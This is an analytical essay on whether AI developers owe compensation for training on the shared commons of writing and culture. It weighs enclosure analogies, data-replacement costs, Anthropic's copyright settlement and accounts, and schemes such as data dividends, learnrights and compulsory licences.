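P. K. G. Williams, of the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, believes that AI companies are in effect taking a shared resource away from the people who use it. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* compares them to the landowners who took over England's common land. A *commons* is a resource that many people make or use and that no one owns. English common land usually did have an owner, a lord, but villagers had rights to graze animals, grow food and collect firewood there. Between about 1600 and 1800, wealthy landowners surrounded much of this land with hedges and ditches and made it fully private, which was called *enclosure*. The villagers lost their rights, and many of them or their descendants ended up working in factories. Some communities had agreed to enclosure in the hope of becoming richer, and a few did, but the historian E. P. Thompson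 called it "class robbery".

Williams thinks AI companies can now do something similar with the scientific literature, free software and human culture in general. Film producers have long made money from Sherlock Holmes, but they could only make one film at a time. AI lets a company profit from nearly the whole of culture at once. Williams concedes that developers build something new instead of seizing what exists, so "in a limited view" they leave the commons untouched, but still considers the essence the same because common wealth becomes private gain.

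The concession matters more than Williams allows. Enclosure left villagers with nowhere to graze their cows, but anyone can still read *Moby-Dick* for free after a hundred developers have copied it. Private gain from common property isn't wrong in itself, since publishers sell *Moby-Dick* at a profit and nobody calls that theft. Enclosure was wrong largely because the villagers lost something, so the comparison with AI depends on what the rest of us lose.

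One possible loss is the work that maintains a commons. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, points out that copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, but that people have limited time to host, check and document it. AI has made this work harder. According to Williams, volunteers who maintain free software now receive floods of bad machine-written code. Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all AI-assisted contributions because so many were unacceptable. These poor contributions come mostly from AI users, not developers. They also harm editors and maintainers far more than anyone else, so any claim the damage creates belongs to them.

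Readers lose access when contributors respond to the copying by restricting their work. White describes artists who no longer think an online gallery is worth keeping, and websites that now require payment, registration or proof that the visitor is human. These restrictions resemble enclosure more closely than the copying does, because they shut out people who used to have access. But contributors impose them, and developers don't profit from them.

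White's larger fear is that free sites will shut down and leave AI companies as the "sole arbiters of access to knowledge". That would be enclosure in the full sense, and it would harm everyone. It hasn't happened. Wikipedia has lost some readers to AI overviews, but its articles are still free.

Developers do restrict access to their own models. OpenAI drew on the open web to train GPT-4, but it doesn't publish the model's weights or let competitors train on its answers. Paine would have let the company keep its improvements. The free software movement's best-known licence, the GNU General Public License, is stricter. It lets you adapt a program, but if you distribute your version, you must do so on the same terms. A similar rule for AI would require developers that train on the commons to publish their models. That would be a reasonable condition for the future, but most people who put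 their work online never set such a condition.

Free access to texts also helps less if you can't afford the machines, just as a right to graze did little for a villager without a cow. Garrido-Merchán notes that only a handful of companies and governments have the computing clusters that leading models need. This is a good argument for the publicly funded computing that the United States and the European Union have begun to offer researchers, but it doesn't show that developers took anything from the people who can't compete with them.

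### Doesn't every business owe the same?

If a developer owes the public for using what earlier generations left, a baker seems to owe it too, since the baker didn't discover yeast, domesticate wheat or invent arithmetic. Watson (2009) raises this objection in a review of *Unjust Deserts* for the *Journal of Markets & Morality*. People rely on their predecessors in philosophy, religion and art as much as in business, and Watson sees this reliance as an ordinary part of human life that needs no correcting.

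Cole, Simon, Alperovitz and Daly would accept that the baker owes something. Simon's tax would fall on the baker and the AI developer at the same rate. The four writers' argument supports high taxes in general, but it doesn't by itself support a special charge on AI.

People who want a special charge can answer that AI draws on the inheritance far more heavily than other industries do. Williams cites Kandpal and Raffel's estimate that paying people to write the training data afresh would cost more than the rest of the work of making a model, and infers that the data are responsible for most of a model's value. But by this measure almost every modern business would owe more than it could pay. A drug company, for example, relies on chemistry that would cost far more to rediscover than any laboratory spends.

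A developer copies the texts themselves, whereas the drug company uses only the ideas in them. That difference supports a claim by living authors who object to copying, but not obviously one by the public, which has no copyright in those texts.

A better way to distinguish developers from bakers is by who ends up with the value of the knowledge they inherit. Alperovitz and Daly borrow the idea of economic rent from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo and use it to mean income that comes from outside forces rather than from anything the recipient did. Anyone can learn to bake, so competition prevents bakers from charging much for knowledge that is thousands of years old, and customers receive its value through cheap bread. A company with few competitors can charge far more than its costs and keep much of the value of the knowledge it inherited.

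The public's claim on AI profits depends partly on how competitive the industry turns out to be. If openly published and distilled models keep prices low, users will get most of the benefit and there will be little excess profit to share. If two or three companies pull far ahead, the excess profit could be enormous. This is an argument for taxing unusually high profits in any industry, including oil and web search.

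Cheap chatbots also work better as repayment to the public than to individual contributors, because governments often give citizens their share of public wealth as roads, schools and libraries instead of cash.

### Losing the creditor

Paine still wrote partly in the language of corrective justice, describing the £15 as compensation for the loss of a natural inheritance. But he would have paid it to a duke's daughter, and to people born long after anyone's ancestors had lost any land. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a leading advocate of basic income, drops the idea of loss. In *Philippe Van Parijs Replies*, he says that people are entitled to such payments because they belong to the community, whether or not they contributed or are in need. He regards our opportunities as largely a matter of luck, so he sees a tax on a highly paid worker as a fee for using one. This is distributive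 justice, and it gives the novelist and the farmer the same claim.

Owing the debt to everyone weakens the claim in one respect. If Bill steals Alice's computer, a court will make him return it, but no citizen can sue for a share of the human inheritance. A legislature has to decide whether to pay and how much, and the next one can reverse that decision. A legislature could also reasonably say that the public already gets its share through schools and hospitals.

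Paying everyone also does not settle a developer's debts to particular people. If Congress had taxed Anthropic and sent every American $20, Anthropic would still have owed the authors whose books it had pirated.

A debt owed to everyone is easier to establish, because the public doesn't need to list contributors or measure what each book added. It also doesn't need to show that anyone lost a commission or that training was unlawful. A developer can't escape the debt by switching to public-domain texts or another model's answers, since these are part of the inheritance or derive from it.

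Paine saw this advantage. He thought employers had built many fortunes by paying workers too little, but that it was perhaps impossible to work out exactly what each worker should have received. He proposed making society the "treasurer" and keeping the money in a common fund. Goodin's general pool for gains with no traceable victim works similarly. The method suits developers' debts to people they can't identify, but it doesn't justify failing to pay authors whose names are on the covers of their books.

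The distributive claim may not depend on the inheritance. Van Trier quotes a 1965 booklet by the economist James Meade, who had belonged to Cole's circle at Oxford. Meade asked what would happen if automation made each hour of work enormously productive while practically all the output went to a few owners. He wanted either to spread property much more evenly or to have the state own it and pay out the profits as a social dividend. His reasoning would apply even if one person had invented the machines alone on Paine's island.

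The inheritance argument mainly rebuts an owner's claim that "I made this, so all of it is mine." It removes an objection to sharing, while Meade gives a reason to share. Meade also better explains why AI might need special treatment, because AI, unlike a bakery, could conceivably make most people's wages collapse. American earnings showed no sign of this up to August 2025, so this part of the case is still a forecast.

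### The dead

Watson's second objection is that if past generations made today's wealth possible, the claim on it belongs to them rather than to living people, because society is not one person who lives for centuries and can collect old debts.

This is a good objection to calling the payment restitution, because nobody can give anything back to Melville. The estates of authors who died more recently can still claim for pirated books, since copyright generally lasts for seventy years after an author's death in Europe, and for many works in the United States. But Melville's copyrights have expired, and his descendants have no more right to *Moby-Dick* than anyone else, so the living inherit it together. This doesn't mean they deserve it, but since no heir has a better claim than another, equal shares are a sensible way to divide whatever the inheritance earns.

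Watson thinks we should be grateful to the dead and pass on what they left us. A government could do this by spending AI revenue on libraries, archives, research and projects like Wikipedia. Cheques to people alive today would do less for later generations, who are heirs too. In the 1970s Jay Hammond, the governor of Alaska, proposed a permanent fund for part of the state's oil revenue because he worried that the oil would benefit only the current population.

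### People in other countries

The same Alaskan fund shows how a public scheme can decide who gets paid. According to BIEN, it has paid a yearly dividend since 1982 to everyone who has officially lived in the state for at least six months. The original plan would have paid longer-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court found that this discriminated against newcomers from other states. Someone who moved to Anchorage last year therefore gets as much as someone born there, and a person who left after fifty years gets nothing. This rule is reasonable for oil that lies under Alaska, but training data isn't tied to any one country in that way.

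Simon says that social capital belongs jointly to the members of a society, and he leaves aside the question of justice between nations. But much of the stored knowledge that makes Americans rich came from abroad. The word "algebra" comes from the title of a book written in Baghdad in the ninth century. If using inherited knowledge creates a debt, it is hard to see why Americans would owe it only to one another. *Rethinking American capitalism* (The Immanent Frame, 2009), a discussion of *Unjust Deserts*, calls the wealth a "common inheritance of humanity" from which the rich exclude most of the world's people.

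Paine also thought his principle applied everywhere. He promised £100 each to a French fund and an English one, if the two countries set them up. Makwana argues in *From Basic Income To Social Dividends* that governments could share the income from common resources internationally. But no world authority can tax AI companies. The governments of the countries where the companies are based are best able to tax them, and their voters may not want to send the money abroad.

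Simon suggests that rich countries can share knowledge at much lower cost than goods, and he doubts that any country can keep a technology to itself for long. A developer could similarly help people in every country by publishing models that anyone can run, if it could do so safely. This would help a software company in Nairobi more than a farmer without a computer.

Van Parijs sees no need to wait for a worldwide basic income before one country introduces its own. That is sensible if people are entitled to the money as members of a national community, but much less convincing if they are entitled to it because the whole world's writing went into the product. An American dividend funded by a tax on OpenAI would pay a Texan who had never written anything online, but not the Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for ChatGPT. The dividend might still be good policy for Americans, but it would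 not reduce any fair pay OpenAI owed the Kenyan workers.

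## How much would be owed, and how much has been paid?

A developer that wanted to pay the Kenyan workers fairly could easily calculate the amount by multiplying the gap between their wage and a fair one by the hours they worked. Developers never paid novelists and forum posters a wage, so anyone who thinks a developer owes them money has to choose another measure.

| Measure | How to work it out | Whom it suits best | Main weakness |
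|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors' loss | Add up the income people lost because the developer used their work | Translators and illustrators who can prove the loss | Most contributors lost nothing |
| Reasonable licence fee | Find what buyers pay for similar material | Publishers and established authors | Prices depend on whether developers need permission |
| Cost of writing the data afresh | Multiply the number of words by what writers would charge | Anyone who wrote a lot | It counts effort, not usefulness |
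| Share of profit | Award the part of the profit that came from the work | Victims of a deliberate wrong, such as piracy | Some developers have no profit |
| Share of company value | Award part of what investors think the developer is worth | People who expect AI to become very profitable | Investors may be wrong |

In the van example, the loss was £0, the fee was £80 and the profit was £500. The cost of writing the data from scratch is like the price of building another van, and the AI company's value is like the price of the taker's whole removal business.

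### Paying people to write it all again

Kandpal and Raffel studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For each one, they estimated what the developer had spent on hardware, electricity and, in some cases, staff. They also estimated what it would cost to hire people to write as much text as the model was trained on. They assumed the writers would produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word.

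These assumptions are deliberately low. A 70,000-word novel would take 39 hours and cost $150. At this speed, the two researchers would have finished their own paper in about two hours, but they say in a footnote that it took considerably longer. By this method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but the fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. However, the assumed wage of $3.85 an hour is two to three times what many of Sama's workers in Kenya took home.

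Even at these rates, the data would have cost more than the training for every model in the sample, typically 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for a model from DeepSeek. Many recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion each. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train large models. The data would have cost more than a tenth of the year's revenue for eight of them, and more than all of it for three. AI companies' revenues have grown a great deal since then, but their datasets have presumably grown a great deal too.

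These figures don't support Williams's inference in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that training data account for most of a model's value. Something can cost more to produce without being more valuable. A swimming pool dug with spades costs far more than one dug with a machine, but it is no better to swim in. DeepSeek's ratio was twenty times GPT-4's largely because DeepSeek spent much less on training. If the data's share of the value followed this ratio, a developer would increase every author's contribution by spending less on chips.

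A developer can't build a chatbot without text, chips and engineers. Much of the web's text had been online for years before anybody had the machines and methods to build a chatbot from it. Computing remains extremely expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on it. A Shapley calculation would divide the credit among text, chips and engineers, but the shares wouldn't have to match what each cost.

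Replacement cost also ignores that authors write for readers, who may already have paid for the book. If ten developers each paid the full cost of writing a novel, its author would receive that cost ten times over. A developer that uses a text is like someone who borrows a van, and owes a charge for the use rather than the full price. Replacement cost is more useful as a ceiling on a licence fee, since no developer would pay more for existing text than it would cost to commission something equally good.

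### Can a company gain from the work and still lose money?

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, shortly before it first sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, one of the largest half-year losses on record. Investors still rushed to buy its shares on 19 November, and by the end of the day the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower total at the same share price, so the two reports must count different numbers of shares.

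Most of the $80.7 billion loss is an accounting entry. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Investors came to value Anthropic much more highly, which made the notes worth more, and accountants record such an increase as a cost to the company. This increase made up $72.4 billion of the loss.

The operating loss, which leaves out such entries, was only $693 million. If you also leave out the shares Anthropic gave its staff and some charitable donations, it made a profit of $1.6 billion. So an author who asked for a share of the profits from those six months could get three different answers from the same accounts.

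A company can also affect its profit by choosing how much to spend. Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it bought $5 billion of short-term computing. If the person who took your van had spent the £500 on a deposit for a second van, you wouldn't accept that they had made no profit. American copyright law deals with this partly by requiring the author to prove only the infringer's revenue. The infringer then has to prove which costs to deduct and which earnings came from something other than the author's work.

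OpenAI's losses are harder to dismiss. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), but it still hoped for a $1 trillion valuation. People who buy shares at that price expect large profits later.

If developers owe a fee for using people's work, OpenAI has gained by not paying it, even though the company loses money, just as a restaurant that loses money still has to pay for its fish. OpenAI's lack of profit matters only if contributors ask for a share of the profit, and they could reasonably ask again in a few years.

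A claim on the company's value is more complicated, because that value is a forecast and could be wrong. But a company can turn the forecast into cash by selling shares, as Anthropic did when it sold 980 million at $83 each. The buyers got part of the company in return, so most of the lasting gain belongs to the founders, staff and early investors, whose own shares are now worth far more than they paid. A contributor who asks for a share of the value is asking for some of those shareholders' wealth. Paying such a claim in shares would be fairest, because the contributor would also lose if the forecast proved wrong.

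### The Anthropic settlement

The largest known payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims in *Bartz*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved it on 20 July in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 books, and by April authors and publishers had claimed payment for 440,490 of them. Any unclaimed money goes to the other claimants rather than back to Anthropic.

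The settlement comes to roughly $3,000 a book. Judge Martínez-Olguín pointed out that this is four times $750, the legal minimum for ordinary copyright infringement and the most common award. Some authors objected that the law allows up to $150,000 per book. She replied that they might have lost at trial and received nothing, and that a very large award might have been overturned on appeal. The sum therefore reflects the risks of a lawsuit more than what the authors lost or Anthropic gained.

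The authors' lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million, and the judge awarded them $101.6 million. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts this at about $2,953 per hour of the lawyers' work. The three authors who brought the case asked for $50,000 each and received $15,000 each. After fees, expenses and a reserve for administering the settlement, about $1.378 billion remains. Divided among the 440,490 claimed books, that is about $3,127 each, before interest.

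The author doesn't necessarily receive all of this. For most traditionally published books the default is an equal split between author and publisher, which would leave a novelist with about $1,560. Authors who published their own books keep the whole payment, and for textbooks the split depends on the contract. Some publishers claimed 100 per cent of the money for books they shared with an author. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), several told the administrator they had done so by mistake.

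The first instalment was $2,203.56 a book. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed it for the week of 23 November 2026, and Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reported on 28 November that authors had begun to receive it. Anthropic originally had until September 2027 to pay the last $450 million. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the share sale moved the deadline to 30 days after the sale.

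Many authors can't claim. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and had been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The list of eligible works has only about 7 per cent as many books as Anthropic downloaded, though many of the downloads may have been duplicates. Several Italian publishers were among those who asked the judge to extend the list. She refused, but copyright owners of excluded books can still sue.

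Authors in the settlement have given up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including any training on them. They can still sue over what Claude writes, or over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. The company must also destroy its pirated files. It says it never used either pirate collection to train a model it released commercially. If that is right, the settlement paid authors for the piracy, and hardly anyone has been paid for the training. A novelist whose book Anthropic only bought and scanned gets nothing from the settlement.

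The owners of 1,802 books turned down the settlement by the deadline, presumably because they hoped to get more by suing on their own. The journalist John Carreyrou is among the authors who have sued separately. In the music industry, Universal Music settled privately with the music generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music did the same with Udio and its competitor Suno a month later. None of the companies published the sums.

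### What developers pay for licences

Kandpal and Raffel list The Atlantic, Vox Media, the academic publisher Wiley, Reddit and the picture agency Shutterstock among the companies that have sold data to AI developers. Most such deals are confidential, but journalists have reported some prices. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year. Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, according to Reuters.

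Reddit had about 17 billion posts and comments when it made its deal with Google, so Google was paying roughly a third of a cent a year for each. The people who wrote them received nothing. HarperCollins, by contrast, asked authors for permission. In late 2024 it offered some non-fiction writers a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, and the author would get half.

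These prices are the best evidence of what a reasonable licence fee would be, but they often cover more than training. A news publisher's deal may also include new articles every day and the right to show extracts to chatbot users. Prices also depend on what the two sides expect judges to decide. A developer may pay partly to avoid a lawsuit, and a publisher may accept a low offer because a court could soon rule that training doesn't require a licence. If American courts decided that training needs permission, fees would probably rise, even though the works would be no more useful than before. So a court can't use today's prices to work out what authors are owed without taking a view on whether they had a right to refuse.

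### One novel and one comment

To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose that Anthropic trained Claude on a 70,000-word novel and a 100-word Reddit comment. Anthropic doesn't say how much text it uses, but Meta's planning document mentioned tens of trillions of tokens, so assume a total of 20 trillion. The novel is about 100,000 tokens long, or one part in 200 million of the total.

Now assume that a court credits all the training data together with 20 per cent of the gain, the share that the playwrights received from MGM, and divides this by length. The novel's share of the company's value would be

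20% × $1.75 trillion ÷ 200 million = $1,750

and its share of the operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 would be

20% × $974 million ÷ 200 million = $0.97

| Measure | The novel | The comment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Perhaps $2, the royalty on one copy | $0 |
| Licence fee | $5,000 for three years, on HarperCollins's terms | A third of a cent a year, on Reddit's terms |
| Cost of writing it afresh | $150 | 21 cents |
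| Share of profit, second quarter of 2026 | 97 cents | Less than a fifth of a cent |
| Share of profit, third quarter of 2026 | $0 | $0 |
| Share of company value | $1,750 | $2.50 |

The sums for the novel range from nothing to $5,000. At the actual cost of *Britannica*, about 80 cents a word, writing the novel again would cost $56,000. The shares of profit and value are rough, because the 20 per cent figure comes from a film and dividing by length gives a page of spam as much as a page of Toni Morrison. If a court chose 5 per cent instead, both shares would fall to a quarter of their size.

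The settlement pays about $3,127 for each claimed book, which is more than the novel's share of the company's value. Authors with a registered book on the list have therefore done fairly well by most of these measures, at least for what Anthropic did in the past. But the whole settlement is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Anthropic's value, whereas the same 20 per cent for all contributors would be $350 billion. Nearly all of that would go to people outside the settlement, many of whom would be due so little that finding them would cost more than paying them.

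## Would data dividends or licence fees repay contributors?

A court would struggle to find millions of people and send each a few dollars, but a government could set up a scheme that pays contributors without a lawsuit. To count as repayment, the scheme would have to pay people who have a claim, and the amount would have to correspond to something a developer owes. People who think authors had a right to refuse will also want the scheme to let contributors refuse.

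### Data as labour

A *data dividend* is a regular payment to people, funded by companies that profit from data those people produced. The idea grew out of an argument known as "data as labour". Companies have mostly treated the reviews, clicks and photographs that people leave online as a by-product that anyone may collect. Several economists suggested treating them as work, and Posner and Weyl proposed "data unions" to win payment for it. In 2019 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for a data dividend but didn't say who would pay or how much.

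Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, listed six decisions in designing a data dividend: where the money comes from, who runs the scheme, which AI products count, whether past data count, whether people receive individual payments or shared benefits such as better schools, and how to value each person's data. They saw two advantages over hiring people to produce data. A dividend can pay for things people did long ago and for things they did for their own reasons, such as rating a film.

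"Labour" is a misleading word for what most contributors did. Someone who reviewed a restaurant in 2012 wasn't working for a developer and didn't expect a wage. The word fits hired data workers much better, but they already received a wage.

Another objection is that some data shouldn't be for sale. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) argues that personal data are tied to a person's dignity and aren't an ordinary commodity. The paper accepts that companies use data to produce wealth, so it is fair to ask who should share in it. But a dividend would be a poor remedy for someone whose private messages were used to train a model, because she didn't want them used.

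### Paying people by how much their data helped

Many supporters of data dividends want each person's payment to depend on how much their data improved a model. Vincent and colleagues simulated this on ten datasets, including bank customers' records, heart patients' records and reviews from Yelp and Amazon. They trained simple programs to sort items into categories, such as spam and not spam, and estimated how much a program's errors would change if each item were left out of its training data.

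Some data makes a model worse, so the scheme needs a rule for what to pay when the data's value is negative. Suppose three people's data changed a model's score by −10, +1 and +2 points, and they have £90 to share.

| Rule | Person at −10 | Person at +1 | Person at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every score by 10, so that the lowest is zero | £0 | £43 | £47 |
| Treat negative scores as zero | £0 | £30 | £60 |
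| Ignore minus signs, then subtract the lowest score | £81 | £0 | £9 |

There is a case for the last rule, although it looks perverse. An item that confuses a program, such as a handwritten 7 with a bar through it, can reveal a mistake that the developer needs to fix.

The simulations measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone receives the same and 100 if one person receives everything. The index for incomes in the United States was 39.1. When each person had supplied one item, the first rule in the table produced nearly equal payments. The other two rules produced some values of around 80, and in one dataset a few people received 25 to 50 times the average payment. In the same dataset, ignoring minus signs gave the median man two and a half times as much as the median woman.

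Paying a fixed sum for each Yelp or Amazon review also led to very unequal payments, because a few people write a large share of the reviews. But when the simulation added up each person's good and bad effects before applying the first rule, the index never rose above 1.6.

These results reflect the rules more than the contributors. The first rule makes payments equal largely because it adds the same large number to everybody's score, which makes the differences between them relatively small. An administrator could get almost any distribution by choosing a suitable rule. The programs were also far simpler than a chatbot, and the estimates were reliable only for the simplest of them. The correlation between the estimates and the effect of actually retraining the program was 0.93 for those, but 0.24 for a neural network. A dividend of this kind would reach contributors, but nobody could show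 that the amounts matched what each person was owed.

### The AI Dividend

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan avoid this problem by paying everyone the same. They published their plan in Politico in 2023, and it also appears as *The AI Dividend* on Schneier on Security, Schneier's blog. It would work like this:

1. A large technology company pays $0.001 for every word its AI generates, if it trained the AI on public data. Images and other outputs carry a similar fee. The company also pays when another business builds its AI into a product.
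2. Hobbyists and small American businesses pay nothing.
3. Every few months, the US Commerce Department divides the whole fund equally among everyone living in the country.
4. In return, the companies receive a licence to train on public data. Copyright still applies if a model's output reproduces protected work beyond what fair use allows.

Schneier and Raghavan expected each person to receive a couple of hundred dollars a year. Paying $200 to about 335 million people would take $67 billion. At a tenth of a cent per word, the companies would have to generate 67 trillion words a year, or about 550 words a day for every resident.

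The fee would have been nearly twelve times the price of GPT-4's output. In mid-2023, OpenAI charged business customers 6 cents for a thousand tokens of output, or roughly 700 words, and the fee on those words would have been 70 cents. The $67 billion is also more than five times OpenAI's revenue in 2025. Companies would have raised prices sharply and many customers would have stopped using the products, so the fund would have collected much less. A fee a hundred times smaller would have added about 12 per cent to the price, but 67 trillion words would then have brought each resident only $2.

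Some of the money would also come from the people it was meant to repay, because a taxed company can often pass the cost on to its customers. Faivre and Cen count this among the pitfalls of taxing AI. An illustrator who uses an image generator every day might pay more in higher prices than she receives in dividends.

Schneier and Raghavan give good reasons for equal shares. Nobody can reliably trace an answer to the people whose writing shaped it, trying would be invasive, and paying by the word would encourage people to post drivel. But the plan would be a poor form of restitution, because American contributors would get no more than anyone else in the country and foreign ones would get nothing. Other countries could charge for AI used within their borders, but Kenya, for example, would collect very little, since its people buy much less AI than Americans do.

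The plan makes more sense as a way to share the human inheritance, like Paine's payments or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. Under the plan, companies get their licence whether or not any particular contributor agrees.

### A right to license learning

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, would give creators much more control. They propose adding a "learnright" to copyright holders' existing rights. Copyright holders would have the exclusive right to license AI training on their work, so developers would need permission. They justify treating AI training differently from human learning on the grounds that machines process text quickly and at low cost. Students and painters could still learn for free, which is the kind of rule McIntyre was looking for.

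The learnright is a property rule in Calabresi and Melamed's terms, so contributors could refuse to license their work for any reason or none. Pasquale and colleagues expect the market to settle on reasonable payments, since AI can learn from many sources. Having many sources would stop one stubborn author from holding up a developer, but it would also let the developer turn down one novel and license another more cheaply. The price of a typical novel could then fall close to nothing. A large news publisher, or anyone else whose material is hard to replace, would do much better.

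The right would go to whoever holds the copyright, which for a translator may well be the client. A law requiring permission for future training would also not help people whose work has already been used to train a model, unless it covered existing models.

### Compulsory licences and levies

A compulsory licence lets people use protected work without asking permission, as long as they pay a price set by law or by an official. American musicians rely on one when they record their own version of a published song. A levy is a charge that a government imposes on a product or company, often for the benefit of a whole group. Several European countries add a levy to the price of devices that people use to copy music.

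India has the most detailed plan for a compulsory licence for AI training. A government committee published it in a working paper in December 2025, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025). Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, but couldn't bypass paywalls to get it. They would pay royalties to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. The collective would pass the money to copyright societies, which would pay the owners, and owners who didn't belong to a society could register for a share. Developers would also have to summarise what they had trained on, so that the collective could divide the money between books, music, films and other kinds of work.

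Another government committee would set the royalty based on AI companies' revenue, as the Indian law firm BananaIP explains in *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India*. Revenue is a better basis than profit because a developer can't reduce its revenue by spending more on computing. The royalty would also apply to AI products already on sale, so it would bring in money for past use, unlike a right that covers only future training.

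The plan doesn't let copyright owners opt out. The committee rejected opt-outs because small creators often don't know they need to object and can't tell whether anyone has copied their work. That is a good reason not to treat silence as consent, but it doesn't justify overruling an author who has said no. SFLC.in's *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* objects that creators would lose control over their work and that the plan ignores free-software licences, whose authors share code on condition that others share their versions too. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* cites an informal survey in Spain, where the government had drafted a similar scheme. The writers surveyed would rather have kept their work out of AI training than licensed it for money. An informal survey is weak evidence, but it fits the complaints about consent that creators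 have made in court.

India hasn't turned the plan into law. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that it had not yet prepared one. In July, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI's request for a temporary order against OpenAI. As Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Justice Amit Bansal held provisionally that OpenAI's training was fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. If that view prevails, a royalty could still be good policy, but it would create a new duty rather than repay an existing debt, so charging for products already on sale would be harder to justify.

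The European Union is also still discussing compulsory payment. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution on copyright and AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026). Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to look for a way to pay for past uses of protected work. But it opposed letting developers buy a general licence for a flat fee (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*). In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission promised to review the existing rules and explore ways to make licensing easier, but it didn't propose compulsory payment.

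The Commission then asked copyright holders, AI companies and others for their views between 29 September and 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Two weeks later, Germany and ten other countries called for new legislation (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). By 3 December, a German-led group of thirteen European countries wanted the EU to make AI companies pay creators (Satellifacts, *UE / Droit d'auteur*, 2026).

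The consultation produced two proposals for collective payment. In *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), the European think tank Open Future argues that individual licensing can't cover most training data, because deals happen mainly between the largest developers and the largest rights holders. It wants developers to pay collectively for training. The paper follows a call by Mistral, a French AI developer, for a European content levy.

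Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, suggests a levy to support open information in general, without giving any individual a right to payment. Its submission, *Key Issues* (2026), only outlines the idea. The levy would suit Wikipedia's editors, whose claim is for help with upkeep rather than a fee, but novelists and illustrators would get nothing from it.

Levies have one political advantage. Faivre and Cen point out that lawmakers may not agree on fair use soon, and a tax could raise money for creators in the meantime. In the United States, Congress can also pass tax bills with a simple majority, while most other bills need more votes in practice. But such a tax doesn't depend on whether developers wronged anyone, so it doesn't establish that they owe anyone a debt.

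### Bargaining as a group

Contributors could also negotiate for themselves. Vincent and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on collective bargaining, want journalists, researchers and artists to form organisations that negotiate with AI companies for a whole profession. Other communities could do the same with the information they produce. These organisations could negotiate terms other than payment, such as limits on what a developer may do with the model, which could help creators whose objections aren't about money.

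American competition law makes it harder for contributors to bargain together over fees. Employees can form a union, but most novelists and illustrators are independent sellers, who may be breaking the law if they agree on a price. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments for a "safe harbour", meaning a clear rule on which joint organisations are legal.

Contributors can bargain as a group only if they can withhold something developers need. Developers already have copies of most of the older web, and openly licensed text can replace much of it for everyday English. Website owners' response to Google's opt-out also shows how hard it would be to keep a group together. News organisations and medical publishers have the best chance of bargaining successfully, because developers need their new material.

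Vincent and colleagues advise members to publish their work in ways that stop developers from getting it without negotiating. If many people did so, more of the web would move behind logins and paywalls, as White fears. The payments would also depend on how badly a developer needed the group's next article, not on what it had gained from the previous ones. The proposal mainly aims to keep people producing useful information, and it does that better than it repays past contributions.

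| Scheme | Who would receive money | What would set the amount | Could a contributor refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend based on each person's data | People whose data the scheme can identify | The formula that the administrator chooses | Not unless the law adds a right to refuse |
| Schneier and Raghavan's AI Dividend | Everyone living in the United States | The number of words and images AI generates | No |
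| Learnright | Copyright holders, especially those who are hard to replace | Negotiation | Yes |
| India's proposed licence | Copyright owners whom the societies can pay | AI companies' revenue | No |
| Creative Commons' levy | Projects that produce or maintain open information | The rate of the levy | The levy itself gives no such right |
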